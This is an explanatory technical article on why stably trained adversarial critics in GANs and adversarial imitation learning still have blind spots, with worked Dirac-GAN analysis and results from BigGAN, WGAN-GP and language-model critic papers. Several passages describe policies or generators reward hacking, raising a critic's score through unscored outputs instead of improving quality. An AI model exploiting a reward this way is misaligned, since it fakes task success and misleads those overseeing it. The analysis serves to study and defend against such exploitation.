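# Stable but exploitable: why adversarial critics that train smoothly can still be fooled

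## What is an adversarial critic, and what does it mean for its training to be stable?

An adversarial critic is a neural network that scores examples by how real they look. It learns from real examples, such as photographs or recordings of an expert at work, and from the output of a second network, the generator. The generator trains at the same time, with the critic's score as its reward. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced this arrangement, called a generative adversarial network (GAN), and compared it to counterfeiters and police who force each other to improve. Researchers use "discriminator" and "critic" interchangeably for the scoring network.

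Critics are useful because they can supply a reward when nobody can write a formula for it, such as for whether an image looks like a photograph of an eye. But training two networks against each other often fails, and researchers have spent more than a decade on stabilizers, which are changes to the critic or its training schedule that keep training from oscillating or collapsing. Many of these work, but smooth training doesn't guarantee that the critic's reward is trustworthy.

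### The two-player game

Write $D(x)$ for the critic's output on an example $x$, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that $x$ is real. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an output $G(z)$. One objective sets the two against each other:

$$\min_G \max_D \; V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{noise}}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

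The first term grows when the critic scores real examples near 1, and the second grows when it scores generated ones near 0. The critic is trained to increase the total and the generator to decrease it. In practice, training alternates between one or more critic steps (Goodfellow and colleagues used one) and a single generator step. The generator's gradient passes through the critic, so the generator learns from the critic's slope, which shows how small changes to an output would raise that output's score.

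For a fixed generator, the best possible critic has a simple form:

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$ are the densities of real and generated examples. An image three times as common in the real data as in the generator's output scores 0.75. Once the generator matches the data exactly, the best critic outputs 1/2 everywhere, so its score carries no information. The score compares an example with the generator's current output rather than placing it on a fixed scale of quality. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator comes to match the data if both it and the critic have unlimited capacity and the critic reaches its optimum at every step. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) cautions that this result does not carry over to the weights of actual neural networks.

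*Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training* (Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to make computer-rendered eyes look like photographs, so that they can be used to train gaze-tracking software. The dataset had 1.2 million rendered images and 214,000 real ones. The generator takes a rendered eye instead of noise and retouches it, while the critic scores each patch of the picture as real or retouched. An extra loss term penalizes large pixel changes to preserve the direction of gaze. The patch-by-patch scoring and a replay buffer, explained below, help stabilize training.

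People who sorted a mix of real and retouched eye images were right 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A gaze tracker trained on raw renderings was accurate to within 7 degrees on 62.3% of images, and training on retouched renderings raised that to 69.4%. Both tests are useful because they measure image quality without using the critic.

### From critic to reward

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to maximize a reward. Imitation learning provides an expert's demonstrations instead of a reward. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) trains a critic to supply the reward. GAIL runs the current policy and records pairs of states and actions $(s,a)$. It then updates the critic to distinguish those pairs from the expert's, updates the policy by reinforcement learning with the critic's output as the reward, and repeats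 the process.

The sign needs care. Ho and Ermon's critic is high for the *policy's* behavior, and the policy minimizes the cost $\log D(s,a)$, which amounts to a reward of $-\log D(s,a)$. Later work usually swaps the labels so that $D$ is high for the expert. The same reward then reads, as in the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025):

$$r(s,a) = -\log(1 - D(s,a))$$

This reward is about 0.7 at $D = 0.5$ and about 4.6 at $D = 0.99$, and it has no upper bound. According to the survey, an overconfident critic can give near-perfect scores to poor behavior early in training, which produces huge reward spikes and unstable updates. One remedy, CREDO, clips the outliers.

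According to *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), the critic's raw output, before it is squashed into a probability, approximates $\log(\rho^E(s,a)/\rho^\pi(s,a))$, the log of how much more often the expert visits a state-action pair than the policy does. This is the same relative score as in the image case, but here the policy receives only the score and not the critic's slope, because gradients do not pass through the environment.

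Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks, most involving simulated robots, each with a known true cost that the policy never received. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. They limited how far each update could move the policy but used no stabilizer on the critic. They judged success by the true cost of the finished policies and did not search for behavior that the critic would score highly despite poor performance.

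### How the contest fails

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced cycling to a game with two numbers. All the real data sit at 0. The generator places all its output at one point, $\theta$. The critic is a straight line, $\psi x$, with high scores meaning "real". Suppose $\theta$ starts to the right of 0. The critic tilts so that points further left score higher, and the generator moves left. The tilt keeps growing along the way, so it is at its steepest just when the generator arrives at 0, and it pushes the generator out the other side. For very small steps the two numbers change at rates

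$$\dot{\theta} = c\,\psi, \qquad \dot{\psi} = -c\,\theta$$

where $c$ is a positive factor that depends on the loss. It follows that $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ never changes, and the pair circles the solution forever. If both players take ordinary gradient steps simultaneously, things are worse: every step, at any learning rate, carries the pair further out.

The opposite problem is vanishing gradients, which occur when the critic is too good. Early in training, the critic can reject everything the generator makes with near certainty, so $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ goes flat. Goodfellow and colleagues got around this by having the generator maximize $\log D(G(z))$ instead. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) describes an extreme case that this change does not cover. If real and generated examples do not overlap at all, there is a perfect critic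 whose slope is zero, and a generator trained against it stops learning.

"Collapse" can mean either mode collapse or training collapse. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) defines mode collapse as the generator producing a few prototypes over and over. Each prototype may look fine, but the variety of the real data is gone. Training collapse is a sudden breakdown of the whole run. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) reports that the image quality of its model, BigGAN, fell from its best to its worst within a few hundred updates.

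### What each stabilizer constrains

**R1 gradient penalty.** Mescheder and colleagues add this term to the critic's loss:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\|\nabla D(x)\|^2\big]$$

R1 penalizes any slope in the critic at real examples, and $\gamma$ sets the penalty's strength. R2 does the same at generated examples. In the two-number game, the penalty makes the two numbers spiral inward instead of circling endlessly. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and on large celebrity portraits, unregularized training quickly ended in mode collapse, while training with R1 stayed stable. Mescheder and colleagues concede that no metric reliably detects non-convergence on data this complex, and they did not test for exploitation.

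R1 alone does not always make training stable. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) tested it on 1,000 distinct kinds of image, and training diverged because the critic's slope at generated images exploded. Training was stable with both R1 and R2, but the classic GAN loss still recovered only 693 of the 1,000 kinds. In BigGAN, R1 at its default strength stopped the collapse but cut the Inception Score, a classifier-based measure of image quality and variety, by 45%.

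**WGAN-GP.** Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, penalize slopes that differ from 1 instead of slopes that differ from 0:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\big[(\|\nabla D(\hat{x})\| - 1)^2\big]$$

Each point $\hat{x}$ is chosen at random on the straight line between a real example and a generated one, so the constraint applies only at such points. Gulrajani and colleagues set $\lambda = 10$ and took five critic steps per generator step. They judged stability by the Inception Score across 200 randomly chosen network designs, and did not measure exploitation. At a threshold of 5.0, 147 designs succeeded only with WGAN-GP, 42 with both WGAN-GP and the standard method, 11 with neither, and none with the standard method alone. Mescheder and colleagues found, however, that WGAN-GP does not settle in the two-number game.

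**Spectral normalization.** Miyato and colleagues replace each weight matrix $W$ in the critic by

$$\bar{W} = W / \sigma(W)$$

where $\sigma(W)$ is the largest singular value, the most that the matrix can stretch any input. A cheap iterative method estimates it during training. If no layer stretches its input, and the activation functions between layers do not either, the critic's raw output $f$ cannot change faster than its input:

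$$|f(x) - f(x')| \leq \|x - x'\|$$

Unlike the gradient penalties, this bound holds everywhere. But it only limits how quickly the score can change as the image changes, not how high the score can go. Two images that lie far apart can still receive very different scores, rightly or wrongly. Miyato and colleagues judged their method by the quality of the generated images, which matched or beat that of earlier stabilization methods.

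One way to stabilize training is to have the critic learn faster than the generator. Heusel and colleagues give the critic a learning rate $b(n)$ and the generator a rate $a(n)$ at step $n$, and their theory requires $a(n)/b(n)$ to shrink toward zero. The generator then changes slowly enough for the critic to settle between generator updates. If the generator changes too fast, it keeps pushing the critic into new regions before the critic has learned the old ones. Taking extra critic steps has the same purpose. Brock and colleagues used both methods, with a critic learning rate four times the generator's in the main BigGAN model and two critic steps per generator step. Both methods constrain only the relative pace of the two networks. To judge their results, Heusel and colleagues introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), now a standard metric for GANs. It measures how far generated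 images are from real ones in the feature space of a separate, pretrained network, and lower is better.

A critic that trains only on the latest output can forget earlier flaws. Replay limits this by also training it on older output. Shrivastava and colleagues take half of each batch of generated images from the current generator and half from a buffer of older images, then overwrite part of the buffer at random. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) applies the same idea to a critic of language-model answers, using a buffer of recent answers that a verifier has passed. It also trains the critic alone for the first 20 steps.

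### Stability and resistance to exploitation

These methods control the critic's slope, the pace of training and the memory of earlier steps. None of them includes a term for true quality, and nobody could add one, because we train a critic precisely when we lack such a term.

Stability is a property of how the two players' parameters change together during training. Training is stable if the losses and the output quality neither oscillate persistently nor collapse. The training curves show, at least roughly, whether this is the case.

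A critic resists exploitation to the extent that its scores match true quality across every output an optimizer could reach, including outputs no generator has made yet. A blind spot is a region where the score is badly wrong, and exploitation means raising the score by moving into a blind spot instead of improving the output. A training run visits only a small part of the reachable outputs, and a good FID describes only the images the generator makes now.

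All four combinations of the two properties can occur:

| | Resists exploitation | Exploitable |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | The ideal game of Goodfellow and colleagues: the critic is optimal at every step, so an output absent from the real data scores 0 as soon as the generator makes it | BigGAN before its late collapse: training ran normally, but when Brock and colleagues froze the critic, the generator broke down at once |
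| **Unstable** | The perfect critic that Miyato and colleagues describe: it separates real from generated without error, but its slope is zero and training stalls | A critic without replay, as Shrivastava and colleagues describe it: training may diverge, and artifacts that the critic has forgotten return |

The BigGAN case used spectral normalization and a faster critic. The critic's loss normally stayed between 0 and 3 but rose above 300 after the freeze, which means the critic was scoring generated images as overwhelmingly real while the generator was collapsing. "Stable" describes only the period before the freeze, since runs of this kind eventually collapsed even without one.

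The perfect critic only loosely fits the category of unstable but not exploitable, because a stalled generator neither oscillates nor collapses. A clearer, hypothetical example pairs a score that equals true quality with a generator whose learning rate is far too high. The generator's output would oscillate indefinitely, but only good output would score highly.

Training stability and exploitability are distinct but related. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains a critic of language-model reasoning, argues that a critic with too few updates gives a reward that is both noisy and open to reward hacking, another name for exploitation. Its remedies are replay, extra critic steps and clipped rewards, all ordinary ways to stabilize training. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI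 Music Interaction* (2025) uses the critic itself as the defense against reward hacking. It adds the reward $-\log(1-D)$ to a task reward that a music model could otherwise exploit, and schedules the critic's updates separately because joint updates hindered stable learning.

A critic that keeps up with the generator can correct a blind spot soon after the generator starts producing outputs that fall in it. But this protection lasts only while the critic is still updating, and it covers only outputs the generator has already produced.

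## Why does reaching a stable equilibrium not remove a critic's blind spots?

A stabilizer can bring the generator and the critic to an equilibrium. Training then makes no further corrections to the critic's scores for the outputs in its training batches, and its scores for all other outputs keep whatever values they had. The two-number game from the previous section is small enough to show this exactly.

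### The Dirac-GAN, worked in full

Mescheder and colleagues call this game the Dirac-GAN, after the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability on a single point. As before, the data sit at 0, the generator's output is at $\theta$, and the critic is the line $D(x) = \psi x$. The logistic function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns the raw score $D(x)$ into the probability that an example is real. Mescheder and colleagues give generated examples the high scores, but the signs below follow *The Benefits of Pairwise Discriminators for Adversarial Training* (2020), where real examples score high.

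The line has slope $\psi$ everywhere, so the R1 penalty is $\gamma\psi^2/2$. With the standard logistic loss, the critic maximizes

$$\log\sigma(0) + \log\sigma(-\psi\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$$

and the generator tries to lower the second term. If both follow their gradients in very small steps, the two numbers change at rates

$$\dot\theta = \psi\,\sigma(\psi\theta), \qquad \dot\psi = -\theta\,\sigma(\psi\theta) - \gamma\psi$$

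Both rates are zero only at $\theta = \psi = 0$. Close to that point $\sigma(\psi\theta)$ is about 1/2, which leaves a linear system:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix}\theta\\ \psi\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0 & \tfrac12\\ -\tfrac12 & -\gamma\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\theta\\ \psi\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of the matrix solve $\lambda^2 + \gamma\lambda + \tfrac14 = 0$, so

$$\lambda = \frac{-\gamma \pm \sqrt{\gamma^2 - 1}}{2}$$

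The real part of an eigenvalue gives the rate at which the pair moves away from the solution, or toward it if the sign is negative. The imaginary part gives the speed of rotation. Without a penalty, $\gamma = 0$ and the eigenvalues are $\pm i/2$, so the pair circles the solution without getting closer. Any $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 turns the circle into an inward spiral. At $\gamma = 1$ the rotation disappears and the pair returns fastest. Stronger penalties slow the return. At $\gamma = 10$ the slower eigenvalue is about $-0.025$, which gives about a twentieth of the rate at $\gamma = 1$.

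Real training takes finite steps of size $h$. If both players step simultaneously and $\gamma$ is at most 1, they converge only when $h < 4\gamma$, which gives a definite value to the "small enough learning rate" in convergence theorems. Mescheder and colleagues also tried a higher learning rate for the critic in the unpenalized game, but it did not help. Whenever $\theta$ is not 0, a steeper line separates the two points better, so a fast critic has no best line to converge to.

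With the penalty, the starting point doesn't matter either, at least for very small steps. The equations above give

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\frac{\theta^2+\psi^2}{2} = -\gamma\psi^2$$

so the distance to the solution never grows, and the pair cannot come to rest anywhere else. In this game R1 does everything one could ask of a stabilizer.

But the critic at this equilibrium is $D(x) = 0$ for every $x$, so it gives a real example at 0 and an absurd one at 1,000 the same probability of 1/2. It does not rank any example above another, and a generator that starts training against it will not move.

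Suppose instead that the critic is frozen earlier, while $\psi$ is still above 0. The generator's rate of change, $\psi\,\sigma(\psi\theta)$, is then positive for every $\theta$, so the generator moves right forever. This happens even if the critic is nearly flat. With $\psi = 0.01$ and the generator starting exactly on the data, the generator is about 900 units away after 100,000 units of training time, and the critic gives it a probability above 0.999 of being real. If $\psi$ is negative, the generator moves left forever in the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues' alternative generator loss, which maximizes $\log\sigma(\psi\theta)$, slows the drift but never stops it. A critic that was still training would have reversed its slope soon after the generator passed 0.

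### A critic that can curve

One could object that no straight line peaks at 0, so the game is rigged against the critic. Give it a second parameter, then:

$$D(x) = \psi x + a x^2$$

Now a good reward exists, since any negative $a$ (with $\psi = 0$) puts the peak on the real data, but little in training pushes the critic toward it. R1 penalizes the slope at real examples, and the slope at 0 is $\psi$ whatever the value of $a$. The loss changes $a$ at the rate $-\theta^2\sigma(D(\theta))$, which falls to zero as the generator reaches the data. R2 has no effect on $a$ once the generated examples also sit at 0.

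So $a$ stops at its value at that moment, which can be above 0. With $\gamma = 1$, linearizing as before shows that the resting point is stable for every $a$ below 1/4. In a run that starts at $\theta = 0.1$, $\psi = 0$ and $a = 0.1$, the generator settles on the data and $a$ settles at about 0.08. The finished critic gives a real example a probability of 1/2 and an output at $x = 10$ a probability above 0.999. It scores every other possible output above the real one. Nothing in the training record would look wrong, because the generator matches the data perfectly and the loss curves are flat. But if we freeze this critic and move the generator slightly off 0, the generator keeps moving farther from the data.

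This resting point is not strictly a Nash equilibrium, a point where neither player could gain by changing alone, because the generator could gain by jumping to $x = 10$. But gradient training moves in small steps, so it does not make that jump. A later section covers empirical studies of where trained GANs settle.

### What the best possible critic leaves open

Perhaps a critic with unlimited capacity would do better. From here on, $D$ is again a probability between 0 and 1. Let $p$ and $q$ be the densities of real and generated examples at some point $x$. That point contributes

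$$p\log D + q\log(1-D)$$

to the critic's objective. Setting the derivative $p/D - q/(1-D)$ to zero gives $D = p/(p+q)$. The second derivative is negative, so this is the maximum. In raw-score terms, the best critic outputs $\log(p/q)$.

The derivation holds only where at least one of $p$ and $q$ is above 0. Where both are 0, the contribution is 0 whatever $D$ is, so every score is equally good. Goodfellow and colleagues note in their proof that the critic need not be defined at such points. The usual shorthand, "1/2 everywhere", is therefore too strong, and *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) states the equilibrium value of 1/2 only for points that the data or the generator covers.

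Suppose an expert robot can walk, jog, or slide on its belly. It walks 75% of the time, jogs 25%, and never slides. The policy doesn't slide either.

| Gait | Expert | Early policy | Best early score | Policy at equilibrium | Best score at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Jog | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Slide | 0 | 0 | anything | 0 | anything |

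A critic that scores the slide 0.01 and one that scores it 0.99 have the same loss, accuracy and training history, but they reward the slide very differently. Under the imitation reward $-\log(1-D)$, the slide earns 0.01 from the first critic and 4.6 from the second, while walking earns about 0.7 at equilibrium.

A true Nash equilibrium would limit the slide's score to at most 1/2, because otherwise the policy could gain by switching to it. The slide could still tie with walking. The policy also learns about a high score only by trying the slide. In a typical softmax policy, the push toward an action is proportional to the probability the policy already gives it. If that probability is one in a billion, there is practically no push, so the policy can stay almost unchanged for a very long time even when the slide would earn a large reward.

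Language models complicate the example because they give every possible response at least a tiny probability. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) study a critic that compares a teacher model's responses with a student model's. They prove that its best score is again the log of the probability ratio, plus a constant for each prompt. The proof assumes a finite set of responses, each with positive probability under both models, so the formula does give the slide's equivalent a definite score.

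A response with a probability of $10^{-15}$ will never turn up in a batch, so training doesn't move the actual critic's score for it toward the formula's value. The formula can also give a high score to a bad response. Suppose the teacher produces some string of gibberish with probability $10^{-12}$ and the student with probability $10^{-15}$. The ratio is 1,000, so a *perfect* critic scores the gibberish 6.9 points above an answer that both models give equally often, because the score measures which model is likelier to produce a response, not how good the response is.

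Outputs can also drop out of the critic's training once the policy stops producing them. Ma and colleagues give the example of a student that abruptly shifts from hallucinated answers to unhelpful refusals, leaving the critic with little further signal about hallucinations. Replay is meant to prevent this forgetting, but it also changes the ratio that the critic learns, as a later section explains.

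### What the convergence proofs cover

The proofs behind the stabilizers are correct, but they don't go as far as showing that the reward can be trusted. They make different assumptions about where training starts, the data, and the networks.

Goodfellow and colleagues show that small enough improvements to the generator's density lead to the unique global optimum, because their objective is convex in that density.

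Mescheder and colleagues work with the networks' weights instead of the density. Their theorem is local, meaning it guarantees convergence only when training starts close enough to equilibrium. An earlier local proof by Nagarajan and Kolter required distributions spread smoothly over the whole space. Mescheder and colleagues also allow data concentrated on a thin surface inside that space, which describes photographs more realistically.

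In 2025, Huang and colleagues extended the theorem to R3GAN, their simplified image generator, and their proof is also local. R3GAN uses a "relativistic" loss, which depends only on the difference between the critic's scores for a real example and a generated one. The older loss can reward a generator for moving all its output just past a single boundary. Comparing real and generated images in pairs removes this shortcut.

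*Stabilizing GANs' Training with Brownian Motion Controller* (2023) has a global proof that covers actual parameters, though only for the Dirac-GAN.

| Proof | Where training may start | Data | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues | Anywhere | Any density | Unlimited capacity; critic optimal at every step; direct updates to the density |
| Mescheder and colleagues, R1 or R2 | Near equilibrium | May lie on a thin surface | Some generator setting matches the data exactly; critic is flat at 0 around the data and can detect any small deviation; small learning rates |
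| Huang and colleagues, R1 or R2 with relativistic loss | Near equilibrium | May lie on a thin surface | The same, except that the critic may be flat at any constant |
| *Brownian Motion Controller* | Anywhere | A single point | Generator and critic with one parameter each |

The theorem's guarantee is local, so it applies only when training starts near equilibrium, which Huang and colleagues say is very unlikely. R1 alone satisfies the theorem's requirement for a penalty, but when they used it on 1,000 kinds of image, training diverged at every strength they tried from 0.1 to 100. Combining R1 and R2 with the relativistic loss let the generator recover all 1,000 kinds, which the classic loss had not done. The full R3GAN model reached an FID of 2.75 on a standard set of face photographs, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, an earlier generator. Huang and colleagues judged stability by loss curves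 and quality by FID and the number of kinds recovered, but they did not test whether the finished critic could be exploited.

Mescheder and colleagues' theorem is also quite explicit about the critic. It guarantees convergence to a whole set of critics, namely those for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\,|D(x)|^2 + \|\nabla D(x)\|^2\,\big] = 0$$

where $D$ is the raw score. They describe the members of this set as different parameter settings for the same function. But the average runs over real examples only, so the condition fixes the critic's value and slope there and nowhere else. The curved critic from above shows the gap. It meets all the theorem's conditions at $a = 0$, and every version with $\psi = 0$ belongs to the set, including those with $a$ above 0 that prefer all other outputs to the real one.

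### Critics with limited capacity

So far the trouble has come from outputs that nobody produces. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, found a different problem, which affects the outputs the generator does produce. Suppose the critic has $p$ parameters. Draw about

$$m \approx \frac{p}{\varepsilon^2}$$

real examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, and let the generator output only those, over and over. Then no critic of that size can open a gap of more than $\varepsilon$ between its average score on the real distribution and its average score on the generator's.

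For any single critic, the average over $m$ random examples is very likely to be close to the true average. A network with $p$ parameters can represent only a limited number of meaningfully different critics, and with $m$ this large, the averages are close for all of them at once. This includes the best critic of that size, so better training doesn't remove the blind spots. More real data doesn't remove them either, because the limit comes from the critic's capacity.

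A critic may barely distinguish two distributions that are very far apart by standard measures. For example, it can find almost no difference between a bell curve in many dimensions and a finite sample from it, even though their Jensen–Shannon divergence is $\log 2$, the largest possible value. The original GAN loss corresponds to this divergence when the critic is ideal.

Arora and colleagues also proved that a stable outcome of this kind exists whatever the real data look like, provided the generator network can produce any single point. A mixture of roughly $p/\varepsilon^2$ generators, paired with a critic that outputs 1/2 for everything, is then an approximate equilibrium in which neither side can gain more than $\varepsilon$. As in the Dirac-GAN, the equilibrium critic cannot rank any sample above another.

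How much this matters in practice is less clear. For a critic with a million parameters and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the theorem gives about 100 million distinct images, which is more variety than most training sets contain. It shows that this many images are enough to fool the critic, but not how few might be. Each image the generator repeats is genuine, so the critic is not wrong to score it highly, but it fails to detect how much the whole collection of outputs leaves out. Arora and colleagues add that if human vision is a network of moderate capacity, the output could still look realistic to people.

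*Distribution Approximation and Statistical Estimation Guarantees of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) describes examples in which the critic's verdict does track a true distance, as long as some generator can reproduce the data exactly. It also proves convergence for networks with specified architectures. These results weaken the pessimistic reading of Arora and colleagues, but they depend on matching the critic to the problem, and a smooth training curve is not evidence of such a match.

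In their experiments, Arora and colleagues used a mixture of five generators and five critics to stabilize training, but did not measure exploitation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the mixture raised the Inception Score from 7.16 to 7.72, while a single model five times as large reached 7.34.

### Good generators from inaccurate critics

If stable training produces good images, it is tempting to conclude that the critic must be measuring the right thing. Wasserstein GANs are the best-studied reason to doubt this. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance one would have to move the generated examples to turn them into the real ones. It also equals the largest gap in average score between real and generated examples that any critic with a slope of at most 1 can produce:

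$$W_1 = \max_{\text{slope}(f)\,\leq\, 1}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[f(x)]$$

This suggests a reassuring reading of WGAN-GP, in which the penalty keeps the critic's slope near 1, so the critic estimates an actual distance between the real and generated distributions and the generator reduces it.

Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) tested that reading in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*. They took two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, calculated the true distance between them (41.21), and trained a WGAN-GP critic on them for 300,000 steps. This was much easier than normal training, where the critic gets ten steps or fewer before the generator changes. Even after a correction for the critic's actual slope, the estimate was still about ten times too small across a range of settings. On a simple two-dimensional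 problem with eight clusters, the true distance at the end of training was 6.92 times the estimate.

They then compared two ways of training a face generator. WGAN-GP estimated the distance badly but made realistic faces. Its loss didn't fall as the faces improved, because the loss reflects how the generator is doing against the current critic. The other method, based on the c-transform, tracked the distance between batches of real and generated images very accurately but made blurry faces.

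One reason is that small batches give a poor estimate of the full distance. Even for a bell curve in 20 dimensions, Stanczuk and colleagues extrapolate that reducing the error to 0.1 would take more than $10^{20}$ samples. The distance is also a poor standard for images, because it compares them pixel by pixel. Batches of blurry images, each the average of a cluster of photographs, come out closer to the data than batches of actual photographs do. A generator that optimizes this objective well will therefore learn to produce blurry images.

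In these experiments, the gradient penalty stabilized training. Stanczuk and colleagues judged the faces by eye and did not try to exploit the finished critics. Their results do undermine the assumption that a critic must be accurate if the generator's output is good. WGAN-GP's critic evidently gave the generator useful directions at each step while being wrong about the quantity it was supposed to estimate. A critic can therefore guide a generator well and still be unfit for use as a fixed scale of quality.

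### Can regularization and architecture fill the gap?

The strongest reply to this argument is that a real critic's architecture constrains how it scores inputs, including ones it wasn't trained on. In *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs*, Franceschi, de Bézenac and colleagues (2021) argue that earlier theory left the critic's gradients ill-defined because it ignored this architecture. They model the critic as an extremely wide network, where changing the score at one input also shifts the scores at others, by an amount that depends on how similar the network treats them as being. The belly slide therefore gets a definite score, influenced by what the critic learned about walking and jogging.

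*Lipschitz Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019) shows that, under a mild condition, penalizing the critic's steepest slope leaves exactly one optimal critic. At each generated example, that critic's gradient is either zero or points toward some real example. This helps explain how GANs can learn at all, because following the critic's scores from points just off the data usually leads back to the data.

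*Don't Let Your Discriminator Be Fooled* (Zhou and Krähenbühl, 2019) reports similar benefits from training the critic to give nearly the same score to a generated image and to slightly altered copies of it. In the Dirac-GAN, this smooths the generator's objective. On CIFAR-10, it cut the FID from 34.25 to 24.06 with the classic loss, while the WGAN-GP penalty reached 30.22. A variant of the method came first in more than two thirds of 55 randomly chosen training setups. Zhou and Krähenbühl measured success by FID, and their guarantee covers only small alterations, on average over the generator's current output. A few of those outputs can still have badly scored neighbors, and the guarantee doesn't cover outputs farther away.

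Limiting the critic's slope constrains its scores tightly only near real examples. Suppose the critic's raw score has a slope of at most 1 everywhere and real examples get a raw score of 0, or a probability of 1/2. An output at a distance of 0.1 from a real example must then get a probability between 0.475 and 0.525, but at a distance of 10, the probability can be anything from 0.00005 to 0.99995. In Stanczuk and colleagues' two sets of CIFAR-10 images, the average distance between optimally paired photographs was 41. At distances that large, a slope limit of 1 hardly constrains how the critic scores an unfamiliar image.

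*Lipschitz-Constrained Discriminators in Generative Modeling* (2026) also shows, for one particular loss and distributions over finitely many points, that the best critic's scores stay bounded at points both distributions cover as the slope limit loosens, because the data constrain the scores there. Where neither distribution has any examples, only the slope limit and the network's inductive biases constrain the scores.

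Those habits determine the score but don't make it correct. At equilibrium the corrections from real and generated examples cancel out, so the score of an output that nobody produces is set by the random starting weights and earlier corrections. Stronger regularization can erase their effects, but it adds no information about quality. In the curved Dirac-GAN, a penalty that shrinks $a$ directly would eventually remove the false preference for distant outputs, but it would also remove any correct preference for the real data, again leaving a critic that is zero everywhere.

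## Do stabilized critics memorize their training data?

Stabilized critics often give low scores to new photographs from the same source as their training set, even though these are what a critic is supposed to score highly. Such photographs should be much easier to score than the previous section's blind spots, which were mostly outputs that neither the data nor the generator produces.

### BigGAN's test

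Brock and colleagues found that the loss of BigGAN's critic fell toward zero during training, then jumped when the run collapsed. It was surprising that the critic could so easily tell generated images from photographs, because the images were the best of their time. The critic may have memorized the training photographs instead of learning a general difference between real and generated images.

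When tested for memorization, critics from runs that had not yet collapsed classed more than 98% of ImageNet training photographs as real, but only 50 to 55% of validation photographs, which they had never seen.

All of these critics had spectral normalization. Brock and colleagues also tried nine strengths of the R1 penalty, from 0.001 to 10, as well as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the critic during training. They judged stability by whether the run collapsed, and quality by Inception Score and FID.

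| Added to the critic | Sudden collapse? | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | Yes, after roughly 165,000 steps | About 99 just before collapse |
| R1, strength 1 | No | 20% lower |
| R1, strength 10 | No | 45% lower, with a maximum of 55 |
| Dropout on the last layer, keeping 80% of units | No | Maximum of 70 |

An R1 strength of 1 was the weakest setting that prevented collapse. Brock and colleagues report that validation accuracy stayed at 50 to 55% regardless of the regularization, though they give no figure for each setting. So R1 could stabilize training, while considerably reducing image quality, and still leave a critic that failed to recognize about half of new photographs. Brock and colleagues did not measure how exploitable the critics were.

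Memorization may contribute to instability. BigGAN's loss gives the critic no gradient from an example it already classifies correctly and confidently. Once the critic has memorized the real images, almost all of its corrections come from generated ones, and these push its scores down. Eventually it misclassifies many real images at once and receives a large correction in the other direction. Brock and colleagues suggest that this caused the sudden spikes they saw in the critic's weights. But the fixes this explanation implies did not work well. A smaller critic or dropout made the results worse, and a loss that never goes flat was stable for only a few thousand steps.

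More data helped keep training stable. On 292 million images from JFT-300M, a photograph collection about two hundred times the size of ImageNet, training stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of steps. Brock and colleagues report no memorization test on JFT. A commenter in *GAN Discriminators Don’t Generalize?*, a forum discussion of the BigGAN result, noted that these runs probably went through the data only a few times. At 2,048 images per step, 500,000 steps amount to about 3.5 passes through JFT, while 165,000 steps on ImageNet amount to more than 250. The JFT critic therefore had far less opportunity to memorize individual images, but stable training doesn't show whether it recognized new ones.

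### Why 50% is stranger than 0%

A critic that had only memorized its training photographs would label those "real" and everything else "generated", so it would get 0% of the validation photographs right. A critic that had learned what photographs look like would get nearly 100% right. The person who opened the forum discussion asked why BigGAN's critic got neither result.

The discussion reached no firm answer. The same person tentatively suggested that the critic "acts nonsensically" on anything outside the training set and the generator's output, and that nonsensical answers come out near 50%. This fits the previous section's argument that training doesn't constrain scores on such images. A score near 50% is still surprising for validation photographs, which resemble the training photographs far more than an arbitrary image does.

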